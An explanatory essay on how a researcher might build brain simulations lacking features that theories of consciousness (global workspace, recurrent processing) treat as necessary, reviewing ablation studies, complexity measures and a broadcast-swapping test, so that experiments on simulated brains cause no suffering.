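# Building brain simulations that lack theorized markers of consciousness

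## Brain simulations, consciousness and the features in question

A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces some of a brain's activity or outputs, such as the firing of its neurons, the rhythms of its regions and sometimes the animal's behaviour. Neuroscientists build these models to test ideas about disease and treatment that they cannot test, or would rather not test first, on a living brain. A model that copied a brain closely enough might also copy whatever makes the brain conscious, in which case it could suffer from the experiments run on it. One proposal for avoiding this is to leave out the features that theories of consciousness treat as necessary.

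A researcher who works on traumatic memories might want to weaken a group of synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other) in the hippocampus, which memory depends on. If she doesn't know whether the change will dull one memory or wipe out many, she might want to try it on a simulated brain first. Neuroscientists think that synapses hold memories, and Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that mistakes in copying synapses into a model could erase or distort what a person remembers, much as amnesia does. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on the route to human brain emulation, gives this kind of testing as one reason to build such models, with mental health research as its example. The Allen Institute (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, presents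 its simulated mouse cortex as a place to test treatments safely.

"Safely" there means safely for patients. Linssen and Koene take it as an axiom that a detailed copy of a human brain will one day run on a computer, and they expect that copy to have sensations, self-awareness and possibly a claim to human rights. If they are right, the researcher protects her patient but risks causing amnesia in someone else. She wants a model close enough to a brain that her result carries over but in which nobody feels anything, and it is not obvious that she can have both.

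### Simulation and emulation

It matters how closely a simulation copies the brain. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008 between mere simulation and emulation. A mere simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail.

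Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The difference matters in practice to the memory researcher because she cannot weaken the synapses behind a memory in a model that lacks them.

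Real models fall between the two, on several scales at once. Zanichelli and colleagues use seven:

- the accuracy of the wiring
- the share of the brain's neurons that the model includes
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity, meaning whether connections change with use
- the detail of each single neuron
- neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for example) that alters how whole circuits respond
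- the resolution in time

Models at the simulation end of these scales have artificial, fixed wiring and only one type of neuron. Models at the emulation end have a verified map of every synapse, connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into compartments, and several interacting neuromodulators. The authors call a model a "minimal brain emulation" if it meets the minimum requirements for an emulation, and they add that such a model can still be inaccurate. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons.

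Simulations of the smallest nervous systems are the most advanced. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and models that connect them to a simulated body reproduce its zigzag crawling. The adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have used its full wiring diagram to predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and the company had not yet released the new part, the link to the body.

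A later release of the male fly's wiring diagram prompted online stunts in which virtual flies played video games and traded cryptocurrency, and some onlookers worried about torturing a virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. The missing loop is good evidence for the claim about uploading, but how strongly it supports the claim about consciousness depends on one's theory of consciousness.

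Simulations of mammal brains have grown in size faster than in biological detail. The Allen Institute and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. The model is biophysically detailed, but it has only about a seventh of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation, run on a Chinese supercomputer, that matches the human brain in number, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each neuron in this model is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. Brain scans set how strongly small blocks of tissue connect to each other, and the program then draws the individual synapses at random within those limits. The synapses never change because, according to the paper, biologists do not yet know enough to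 set the rules of plasticity across a whole brain. A model built this way can produce normal-looking or epileptic-looking activity, but it holds no one's memories because its synapses were placed at random.

A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has run a network of comparable ambition, with as many neurons as the human cortex, 20 billion. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who said of that work that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain". Researchers don't yet have enough data to do that. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Stanford's planned digital twin of the human brain will start with five years of data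 collection, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The researcher with the traumatic memories is therefore planning for a model that does not exist yet, though she could already try parts of her plan on partial models.

### What "conscious" means, and what counts as evidence

The word "conscious" has at least two meanings. A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives seeing a screen, hearing birdsong and feeling an itch as examples of conscious experiences, and the brain's regulation of hormones as an example of a process that is not conscious. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information for reasoning, report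 and the control of action. People can usually report what they experience, so the two are hard to distinguish in everyday life, and philosophers disagree about whether either can occur without the other.

The risk of harm depends on phenomenal consciousness. A system that used information about damage to steer its behaviour but felt nothing would have some access consciousness and no pain. This distinction is harder to apply to memory. Butlin and colleagues list storage among the brain's unconscious processes, since a stored memory, such as the address of a childhood home, usually has no effect on what a person experiences. In principle, the researcher could inspect stored memories in a model that never recalls any. But her patients' suffering comes from recall, which is clearly an experience.

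Suppose a researcher finds a feature that seems to go with consciousness and builds her model without it. What she can conclude depends on how the feature and consciousness are connected. If the feature is necessary for consciousness, a model without it is not conscious. This is the strongest connection, and her plan depends on it.

Laboratory work on the brain more often looks for a neural correlate of consciousness. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (Sattin, Magnani and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition, which is the minimum neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept. Mechanisms that are sufficient for a percept may not be necessary for it. Striking a match, for example, is part of a minimal set of conditions for starting a fire, but lightning can start one too. Likewise, disabling a correlate removes one way of producing an experience, but there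 may be others.

Weaker again is a marker, a feature whose presence someone treats as a sign of consciousness. Its absence shifts the odds by a definite amount:

odds of consciousness once the marker is absent = odds beforehand × (share of conscious systems that lack it ÷ share of unconscious systems that lack it)

In a hypothetical case where one in five conscious systems and four in five unconscious systems lacked the marker, finding it absent would cut the odds that a system is conscious to a quarter of what they were. Doctors can estimate the real rates for people by comparing a measurement with what patients say after waking. Nobody has such rates for simulated brains, and using the human rates assumes that the marker is equally good evidence of consciousness in a computer.

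### Four theories and one measurement

Claiming that a feature is necessary for consciousness requires a theory of consciousness. Sattin and colleagues counted 29 such theories in 68 articles from 2007 to 2017, and 18 of the theories appeared in only one article each. Most of the features that a modeler might leave out of a brain simulation come from four families of theories.

- On global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as those for speech and planning. Content that stays inside one specialised process remains unconscious, however sophisticated the processing is.
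- On recurrent processing theory, experience arises when signals loop back within the perceptual areas of the brain, from later stages to earlier ones or within a stage. A signal that only sweeps forward can guide a response without producing any experience.
- On integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its causal powers as a whole exceed those of its parts taken separately, a quantity written Φ (phi). This concerns physical causes, so what counts is the machine that runs a simulation and not the brain that its program describes.
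- On higher-order theories, a state such as seeing red is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. Without this self-representation the seeing may still affect behaviour, but it is not an experience.

Coupling between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, does not belong to any single family of theories. Sattin and colleagues found that the thalamus and the hippocampus were among the subcortical structures that theorists named most often. The hippocampus is part of the brain's memory circuits, so a simulation that kept those circuits would also keep a structure that theorists often link to consciousness.

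Butlin and colleagues have turned several of these theories into a checklist, which they updated in 2025. They designed it for AI systems, but the logic applies to any program. They take as a working hypothesis computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. From each theory they then derive "indicator properties" that one can look for in a system's workings, fourteen in the 2023 version. Recurrent processing theory yields two, loops in the modules that handle input and the organised perceptual representations that those modules generate. Global workspace theory yields four:

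- specialised modules that work in parallel
- a limited-capacity workspace with a bottleneck
- broadcast from the workspace to all modules
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can consult one module after another

Higher-order theories contribute another four markers, including a monitoring process that tells reliable perceptions from noise. The rest come from theories of attention and prediction, and from work on agency and the body. Integrated information theory contributes none because it is incompatible with the working hypothesis. The markers concern a system's inner workings because behaviour is a poor guide to consciousness. A system can learn to imitate human behaviour while operating quite differently.

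Each indicator is necessary for consciousness according to at least one theory, but Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious. They hold that each indicator should be weighted by the evidence for its theory and by one's confidence in computational functionalism. When applied to a model with parts missing, this method supports only a modest conclusion. If the memory researcher thinks workspace theory has a 40% chance of being right and she removes broadcast completely, then her model isn't conscious if workspace theory is right. The other 60% belongs to rival views, and on some of them the model may be as conscious as it was before.

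The best-known marker of consciousness is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). A doctor applies a magnetic pulse to the scalp, which stimulates the cortex beneath, while electrodes record how the activity spreads. The score depends on how much the recording can be compressed. Activity that stays close to the pulse or repeats the same wave everywhere compresses well and scores near 0. The score is closer to 1 when the activity is widespread and varies from place to place and moment to moment, because the recording is then harder to compress.

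Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, reanalysed recordings from 15 healthy people, five under each of three anaesthetics. When awake, the volunteers had PCI scores above 0.31, the threshold set by earlier work. Those given propofol or xenon scored below it while anaesthetised and recalled nothing on waking. Those given ketamine were just as unresponsive, but their scores stayed above the threshold, and they all later described dreamlike experiences. PCI impresses clinicians because it matched what people later reported rather than how they had looked. However, the sample was small, and the comparison relies on memory, so it would miss any experience that someone had and forgot. The threshold also comes from human brains. PCI can be used as a marker without a theory of consciousness, but a low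 score does not show that a necessary condition for consciousness is missing.

### Four ways to lack a feature

If the researcher decides to leave out the signals through which distant brain regions affect one another, she could mean at least four things.

She could cut the connections. In a model like CerebroSim, a table gives the probability of a link between two blocks of tissue, and she would set its entries to zero. A surgeon who severs a bundle of nerve fibres does something similar, which leaves the wiring different from that of an intact brain.

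She could instead leave all the wiring in place and change the parameters to move the model into another state. Breyton and colleagues did this with a model of 84 brain regions linked according to a scan of a healthy person. One number, the global coupling, scales the strength of all the links together. The team delivered a simulated pulse and divided the complexity of the next ten seconds of activity by the complexity of the same run without the pulse. (This ratio is not the clinical score, so the 0.31 threshold does not apply to it.) With the coupling near 0.55, the pulse could raise complexity fivefold. Well above or below that value, it made almost no difference, although the wiring was the same. Silencing neurons is another way to change the state without changing the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of rat cortex in which researchers held down the voltage of chosen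 neurons, leaving their connections in place, and reproduced what happens when experimenters switch off neurons in live animals.

Another option is to get the same behaviour from a different structure. The diary-trained language model is an extreme case. A less extreme one, also from Zanichelli and colleagues, is a set of general-purpose neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted roughly 20 seconds of neural activity without an explicit model of the biology, and no part of them has to correspond to a particular worm synapse.

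Finally, she could run exactly the same program on different hardware. Every simulated spike would then occur just as before, but the physical events in the machine would be different. CerebroSim shows how much a simulated brain can differ from what physically happens in the computer. In one mode, it does not store its synapses. When a neuron fires, the program recomputes that neuron's connections from a fixed random seed, gets the same ones each time, and discards them after use. The simulated brain therefore has permanent wiring even though the computer keeps no lasting record of its individual synapses. In a test on a small part of the model, this cut memory use to about 22% of the usual amount. Linssen and Koene warn, however, that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how a network behaves. If the new hardware stores numbers with 8 bits instead of 64, the model may therefore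 end up in a different state too.

Breyton's 84-region model illustrates why these cases need separate verdicts. When its coupling is set to 0.55, a pulse sets off varied cascades of activity. If a researcher cuts the long-range links, the regions act independently and a pulse does not spread. Lowering the coupling to 0.27 instead produces similar recordings, with regions acting mostly independently, but leaves every link in place. Raising it to 0.65 also flattens the response, in this case because the regions hold each other in a fixed pattern. An unrelated network trained to reproduce the original's recordings, including its responses to pulses, would score as high as the original while having none of its links. Moving the original to another computer does not change its recordings.

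Someone judging by the recordings alone would group the cut model with the turned-down one, and the imitation with the original. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on internal organisation would have to separate the imitation from the original. A defender of integrated information theory would first want to know what computers the models run on, and might reach different conclusions about whether the original is conscious on different machines. The memory researcher would probably be tempted by the turned-down model, since it keeps every synapse that she means to weaken, but it is also the one that a single wrong parameter value could return to the state she is trying to avoid.

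## Removing global broadcast

Under global workspace theory, the specific feature the memory researcher would remove from her model is broadcast. Broadcast is harder to find in a simulated brain than to describe, because the theory began as an account of the mind and was only later applied to neurons.

### From Baars's workspace to neurons

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988. He proposed that the specialised processors work in parallel and unconsciously, and that their contents compete for a place in the workspace. For example, when an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people see one picture and then the other, but not both together. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), Baars held that a content stays in the workspace only if the processors that receive it send positive signals back, so a strong signal is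 not enough to win the competition.

In the neuronal version, cells fill these roles. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, treat most of the brain as processors with short or medium-length connections, and add a distinct set of "workspace neurons" whose long fibres excite neurons in many distant areas. These neurons are especially common in the prefrontal, parietal, superior temporal and cingulate regions of the cortex. Baars had tentatively placed the workspace in the thalamus, but Dehaene and Changeux think that long-distance links within the cortex are essential, so removing global broadcast on their version means cutting those links.

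They describe conscious perception as a sequence:

1. A stimulus activates the processors that deal with its features, and activity passes upward from area to area.
2. If the stimulus is strong and long enough, it excites workspace neurons in the higher areas, and these send excitation back down to the areas that activated them.
3. The loop now sustains itself, and activity jumps suddenly across distant areas. This is ignition. Neurons that represent competing contents are inhibited at the same time.
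4. While the ignited state lasts, its content is available to every processor that the workspace neurons reach. This is broadcast.

A stimulus that gets no further than the first step still activates its own processors, but the person does not report perceiving it.

### The 2005 simulation

Dehaene and Changeux built a small network to see whether this sequence would occur. Its basic unit is a column of 120 simulated neurons, 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory, which represents a patch of cortex and the piece of thalamus connected to it. The network has four areas in a hierarchy, A to D, and each area has one column for each of two possible stimuli, for a total of eight columns and 960 neurons. Signals move up the hierarchy one area at a time, while top-down connections run from each area to all the areas below it. Within an area, the two columns inhibit each other, so the two stimuli compete.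 A parameter that can be thought of as vigilance represents the chemical signals from deep in the brain that keep the cortex awake.

A single column stimulated on its own fired for as long as the stimulus lasted, and then its activity quickly fell. In the full network, a very brief stimulus also sent a brief pulse up through the areas. But if the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, the higher areas excited the lower ones strongly enough to keep the activity going, and the columns for that stimulus stayed active together for 200 to 300 milliseconds, even when the stimulus was shorter than that. Neurons in the lowest area fired in two bursts, one as the signal went up and another when the top-down excitation arrived.

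The figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on the chosen settings. Ignition stops because the main excitatory neurons tire, and when the modellers switched this fatigue off, the activity went on almost indefinitely. They regard it as a general result that, at any given settings, a brief stimulus above the threshold sets off activity of a roughly fixed duration. Ignition was also all or none. When they presented the same near-threshold, 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, the later burst was either intense and prolonged or absent, depending on small fluctuations in the network's ongoing activity.

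Disabling the top-down connections eliminated the later burst but not the early one. No stimulus produced ignition, and activity lasted only as long as the stimulus, as it had in the single column. With weaker or sparser top-down connections, the network could still ignite but needed a longer stimulus. Beyond a critical degree of weakness or sparsity, no stimulus was enough.

If the memory researcher weakens the feedback in her model instead of disabling it, the network may still be able to ignite. She might halve the feedback's strength, see no ignition with short cues, and conclude that she has removed it, even though a longer cue would have triggered it. The threshold also depends on vigilance. At the highest of three vigilance settings, a stimulus of 5 milliseconds could ignite the network, while at the lowest it took more than 30. When vigilance was below that range, even long and intense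 stimuli failed, although every connection was in place.

Depriving the model of input would not reliably prevent ignition either. The intact network sometimes ignited without any stimulus, with activity starting in the top area and spreading downward. At high vigilance, it produced a steady stream of these episodes. A simulated brain with no eyes or ears might do the same.

The ablation also left each column's internal feedback loops in place, including one that runs from the thalamus through the layers of the cortex and back in about 25 milliseconds. Dehaene and Changeux think processing inside a column can occur without conscious access. But the neuroscientist Victor Lamme has proposed that loops local to the visual areas may be enough for a form of experience, so he could not accept this network as a model of a brain that lacks the relevant feature.

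The simulation also omits part of the theory. Broadcast, in the sense of delivery to many different processors, never occurs in this network, because areas C and D have nothing beyond them to broadcast to. The paper proposes that in a fuller model ignition would spread further and so carry the identity of the stimulus to the rest of the brain. That is plausible, but the simulation demonstrated only the loss of ignition, and the loss of broadcast is an inference. The paper also describes the network as artificial and highly simplified, and doesn't claim that the intact version is conscious. The ablation therefore shows how the proposed mechanism breaks down, but it can't show that an experience stopped.

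### Ignition across the cortex and after damage

*Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* (Castro, El-Deredy and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for long-range connections in a model of the whole cortex. The model represents each of 66 cortical areas by a single firing rate and connects them according to brain scans of five men. Castro and colleagues varied one number that multiplies the strength of all long-range connections, much as Breyton and colleagues did with their global coupling, though values on the two scales are not comparable.

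Below a value of 0.945, no area ignited, whatever state the simulation started in. Between 0.945 and 2.545, a cortex that started quiet stayed quiet, but one that started with high activity kept some areas ignited, from 11 at the bottom of the range to 59 at the top. Above 2.545, nearly the whole cortex ignited from any starting state. An area cut off from the others had only one stable level of activity at these settings, so the ignition came from the long-range links.

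Castro and colleagues also randomised the wiring, moving connections in some versions of the model and shuffling their strengths in others. Every version could still ignite, although it took stronger coupling than with the human wiring. A modeller who randomises the connections between areas to make broadcast impossible may therefore only raise the threshold for ignition. However, "ignition" here means a switch to a high firing rate without any stimulus. The model has no content to broadcast, so the result bears on only one part of the theory.

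A more recent paper co-written by Changeux, *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* (Achilli, Cautru and colleagues, 2026), models damage to a workspace. The team trained a network of 149 spiking neurons on a memory task. The network receives a digit from 0 to 3, then nothing for 150 to 250 milliseconds, and then a signal to respond if the digit was even. The workspace consists of 144 of the neurons, arranged in four columns. The team silenced some workspace neurons, either in one cluster, as a stroke might, or scattered across the network, as in a diffuse head injury. They then let the network run for another ten seconds. Scores were around 0.95 with very small lesions, where 0.5 is chance.

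| Neurons silenced | Score after a clustered lesion | Score after a scattered lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of excitatory | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 21% of excitatory | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 43% of inhibitory | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 86% of inhibitory | 0.53 | 0.59 |

With 34% or more of the excitatory neurons silenced, both kinds of lesion brought the network down to chance.

Two findings from this experiment should worry anyone planning an ablation. The synapses continued to change after the damage, and the surviving neurons reorganised well enough to compensate for small lesions, so a model that tests as lacking broadcast might regain it with further learning. Performance also partly recovered when Achilli and colleagues strengthened the remaining inhibitory connections, which imitates a drug that revives a few patients with disorders of consciousness. After a scattered lesion removed 86% of the inhibitory neurons,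 making the remaining inhibitory connections 70% stronger raised the score to 0.73. This result comes from ten runs, and its p-value of 0.015 misses the stricter threshold of 0.0045 that the team set to allow for multiple comparisons. If the effect is real, adjusting one parameter can partly restore a function that a lesion removed.

But the model has a serious weakness as a test of removing broadcast. Its excitatory connections stay within their own column, and only inhibitory ones run between columns, so it lacks the long-range excitation that defines the workspace in the 2005 version. The lesions silence cells but cut no long-distance excitatory links. The authors treat the score as an index of ignition and sustained activity, and they warn against reading it as a measure of awareness. A low score can also result from local damage, since they report that a small clustered lesion did its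 harm by knocking out a single column.

### What the theory requires

The neuronal theory clearly implies that the 2005 network would lack conscious access if its top-down connections were disabled, because ignition would not occur. If the connections were only weakened, access would become rarer but remain possible. Whether a lack of conscious access also means a lack of experience depends on how one reads the theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that its proponents are not always clear about which kind of consciousness they mean, but interpret the theory as covering phenomenal consciousness as well. If it covers only access, the memory researcher cannot infer anything about whether her model can suffer from the fact that broadcast has been removed.

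She also needs to know which part of the sequence is essential. The best evidence that ignition accompanies human consciousness, even when people don't have to report anything, comes from a listening experiment. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) played faint vowels in noise to 20 people and recorded their brain activity from the scalp. If the brain's response grows smoothly with loudness, repeating the same near-threshold sound should produce roughly similar responses. If the response is all or none, the same sound should sometimes produce a large response and sometimes almost nothing, so variability should peak near the threshold. The variability did peak there from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound.

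The brain response was also either high or low, with little in between, in sessions where the participants had no task to do with the sounds. The researchers asked at random moments what was on the person's mind, and participants answered "the sound" 19% of the time. The state of the preceding brain response predicted these answers better than chance, so the all-or-none pattern is probably not just a by-product of deciding what to report.

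Even so, a pattern that goes with consciousness in people need not be necessary for it in everything else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it isn't. They ask what a workspace is useful for, and answer that it sorts important information from unimportant, keeps a single coherent picture of the world, coordinates the processors and catches errors. None of this seems to need a sudden jump in neural activity. In their view a system is conscious if it meets four conditions:

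- it contains modules that process information in parallel
- the modules' outputs compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which ones win
- the workspace maintains these representations and works on them, partly to make them coherent
- it broadcasts the results back to "sufficiently many" of the modules

Their argument from usefulness is not conclusive, because consciousness could depend on a feature of brains that does nothing useful. They also acknowledge a rival approach that looks for closer similarity to the brain's own mechanisms. The disagreement affects what the researcher needs to remove. Suppose she changed her simulated neurons so that their activity rose gradually instead of jumping. Dehaene and Changeux would find no ignition in the model, but information might still reach every module, so Goldstein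 and Kirk-Giannini could still count it as conscious. Removing broadcast itself is safer, because both versions of the theory require it.

A model might also have an intact workspace that happens to be idle. In the cortex simulated by Castro and colleagues, the same wiring at the same coupling could be quiet or ignited, depending on how it started. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions describe what a system does, such as selecting and maintaining representations, so an idle network with the right wiring would not seem to satisfy them. If so, the capacity for broadcast is not enough for experience. It is still a hazard because the network might ignite spontaneously, as the 2005 network could, so a researcher who relies on the quiet state would have to watch the model for the entire run.

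How much broadcast the researcher must remove is less clear. Butlin and colleagues' indicator requires broadcast to all modules, so on a strict reading she would only need to disconnect one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject this reading with a thought experiment in which a conscious system gains a module that sends information to the workspace but receives none back. It would be odd if this addition ended the system's experience, so they require broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules, without specifying a number.

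Sergent and colleagues' data suggest that conscious hearing may require fewer brain areas than the full workspace. When listeners had a task, activity more than 250 milliseconds after the sound included areas involved in planning movements. When they had no task, those areas were no longer active, but a network that seemed to include temporal, parietal and inferior frontal regions was. Sergent and colleagues call this smaller network a "global playground", in which the brain shares and maintains sensory content without yet using it for anything in particular. They concede that scalp recordings locate activity poorly and that the late response might come from the temporal lobes alone. If the playground is real, a model without areas for decision and action could still have everything needed to hear a sound consciously.

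Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the objection that their conditions are too easy to meet. It describes a network of five neurons: two that sense, one that controls entry to a "workspace", one that processes what gets in, and one that moves a robot's arm. This network comes close to satisfying the conditions, and one with a few more neurons might satisfy them fully, but hardly anyone would call it conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the objection and suggest that the theory might be missing a further condition, such as agency or having a point of view. The objection also matters for removing broadcast, because a researcher who cuts a simulated cortex into several pieces may have made several small workspaces, and the theory has no agreed minimum size below which she could ignore them.

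She could also leave the workspace alone and delete the modules it serves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider this case and report no strong intuition that what remains would be conscious. It would fail their conditions, since no modules would be left to compete for entry or receive a broadcast. This is probably the cleanest removal available on the theory, but the absence of an intuition is weak evidence for it. It would also do little for a study of memory, because Dehaene's earlier work lists long-term memory among the main modules connected to the workspace, and she would have to delete the thing she wants to study. Enlarging the workspace to remove the bottleneck would not help her either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more.

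### Checking that no broadcast takes place

A wiring diagram shows where information could travel, but not whether the receiving processes use it. On global workspace theory, that use is the point of broadcasting. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) develops a test for it. The paper tries the test on artificial language models, mostly small ones built for the purpose, but the logic applies to any network whose activity an experimenter can read and overwrite.

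In the main example, one module stores who is holding each object and another stores where each person is. The network has to combine the two to work out where the football is. If it answers correctly but fails when the channel between the modules is cut, the channel was carrying information needed for the answer. That information could have been the holder's name, which the receiving module then looked up in its own memory, or the finished answer, which the receiving module merely passed on.

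He and Wu separate these cases by swapping the message. In the story that the network is working on, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. Partway through, they replace the message with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The network's answer then reveals what the receiver does:

- "room" means that it ignored the message
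- "kitchen" means that it passed on an answer worked out elsewhere
- "hospital" means that it took Bill's name from the message and combined it with its own knowledge of where Bill is

The test gave the right diagnosis in all 4,096 cases on small networks built either to pass on answers or to combine information. In the four main models, the swap produced the combined answer 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% without it. In a version closer to what "global" is supposed to mean, one message went to three receivers with different knowledge, and all three gave their own correct combination in 84% of trials.

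Two results bear directly on ablation. One design had all the expected parts of a workspace, including competition and broadcast to all modules, but one of its modules could read all the information by itself. Blanking out everything that the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and swapping in another story's broadcast changed none of them. Removing that broadcast would have removed something the model hardly used. A different pair of models had a second route between the modules and were trained to manage with either. Blanking the workspace made it look unimportant, with only 22 of 512 answers lost in one model and 6 in the other, because the second route took over. The models did use the workspace when it was intact, since swapping in another story's broadcast changed 76 answers in the first model and 134 in the second to the answer that combined both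 stories.

The memory researcher would be looking for a negative result, which is harder to establish. She could give her simulated brain two different cues, copy the activity of the suspected workspace neurons from one run into the other, and see whether distant regions respond to the copied content. She would have to do this in the intact model first, because if the swap had no effect there, its failure in the ablated model would prove nothing. The swap should then fail throughout the ablated model, not only across the links she cut, since the information may still travel by another route. She would need to repeat the test with long cues, at the highest vigilance the model allows, and again after any period in which its synapses could change. The results will also be harder to interpret than those from He and Wu's stories, because a region of simulated cortex does not produce words.

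If the ablation passes, she can still study part of her question. The early burst of activity survived in the 2005 network, so she could measure whether a cue still activates the pattern that the weakened synapses used to support. She could not observe the memory coming to mind and holding the model's attention because, on this theory, both require the broadcast she removed.

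## Removing feedback loops

Removing broadcast can leave local feedback loops in place, as it did in Dehaene and Changeux's network. According to recurrent processing theory, the memory researcher's model might still feel something because of those loops, so she has to remove them too.

### Lamme's stages of seeing

Victor Lamme, of the University of Amsterdam, based the theory on what happens in the first few hundred milliseconds after a picture appears. Signals pass from the eye through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through a series of higher visual areas. This feedforward sweep reaches the top of the sensory system within about 100 milliseconds, according to *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*. Each area it reaches also starts sending signals back to earlier areas, and neurons within an area exchange signals with their neighbours. This exchange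 is called local recurrence while it stays within the sensory areas. It may then become global recurrence by spreading to frontal and parietal areas that deal with attention, planning and report.

Lamme argues that experience begins at the stage of local recurrence, and that a feedforward sweep stays unconscious even if it reaches the motor and prefrontal areas. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) reviewed how the visual system processes stimuli that are fully invisible, that people say they cannot see, that they do not attend to, or that are in plain view. The brain extracts features and categorises objects even when the stimulus is invisible. It groups parts into wholes and separates figures from their background when the stimulus is in plain view or merely unattended. Lamme concludes that organising the scene in this way is what distinguishes conscious from unconscious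 seeing. Because this organisation depends on feedback but not on attention, he sees no reason to think that experience requires global recurrence.

Lamme's argument is weakest where it relies on unattended stimuli. An experiment can show that a person's brain separated a figure from its background while she was attending to something else. It can't establish whether she experienced the figure, since asking her about it draws her attention to it. A workspace theorist can accept all of Lamme's data and hold that the organised scene stayed unconscious until it was broadcast. Experience may also occur without sensory loops. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, people consciously detected a word after its sensory trace had gone. If the trace really had gone, the loops can't have been sustaining the experience.

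The brain is also full of loops in circuits that nobody associates with consciousness. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, the theory therefore needs to specify which kind or degree of recurrence produces experience. Otherwise, a modeller doesn't know which loops to remove, and only removing all of them would be safe. Lamme worked out the theory for vision, so applying it to a recalled assault, the sort of experience the memory researcher worries about, is an extrapolation.

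### What happens when something blocks the feedback

An experimenter can interfere with feedback by showing a second picture. In backward masking, one picture appears very briefly and another follows about 40 milliseconds later. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* gives Lamme's interpretation, in which the first picture still sets off its feedforward sweep, but the sweep from the second suppresses the recurrent processing of the first, and the person doesn't see it. Although people don't report seeing the masked picture, enough processing remains for it to influence their responses. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an experiment in which people report which way a clearly visible arrow points. They answer faster if an arrow that flashed just before it pointed the same way, even when they didn't see the earlier arrow.

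Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, measured how much of each stage survives masking. They showed 29 young men patterns containing three black discs, each with a wedge missing. When the gaps line up, people see a triangle that isn't there. Earlier research links this illusion to feedback from higher visual areas, whereas the brain registers differences in contrast during the first sweep. The team trained a computer program to detect both in scalp recordings. It detected contrast best 86 milliseconds after the picture appeared and the illusion best after 273. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, masking lowered the program's score by only 0.012 for contrast but by 0.123 for the illusion, which it could then no longer detect. The men also became poor at telling whether the illusion was present.

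Lamme's theory predicts this result, but the result is evidence only about the judgement the men had to report, which was whether they saw a triangle. They may have had some experience of the discs, or a brief experience of the triangle that the mask ended before they could answer.

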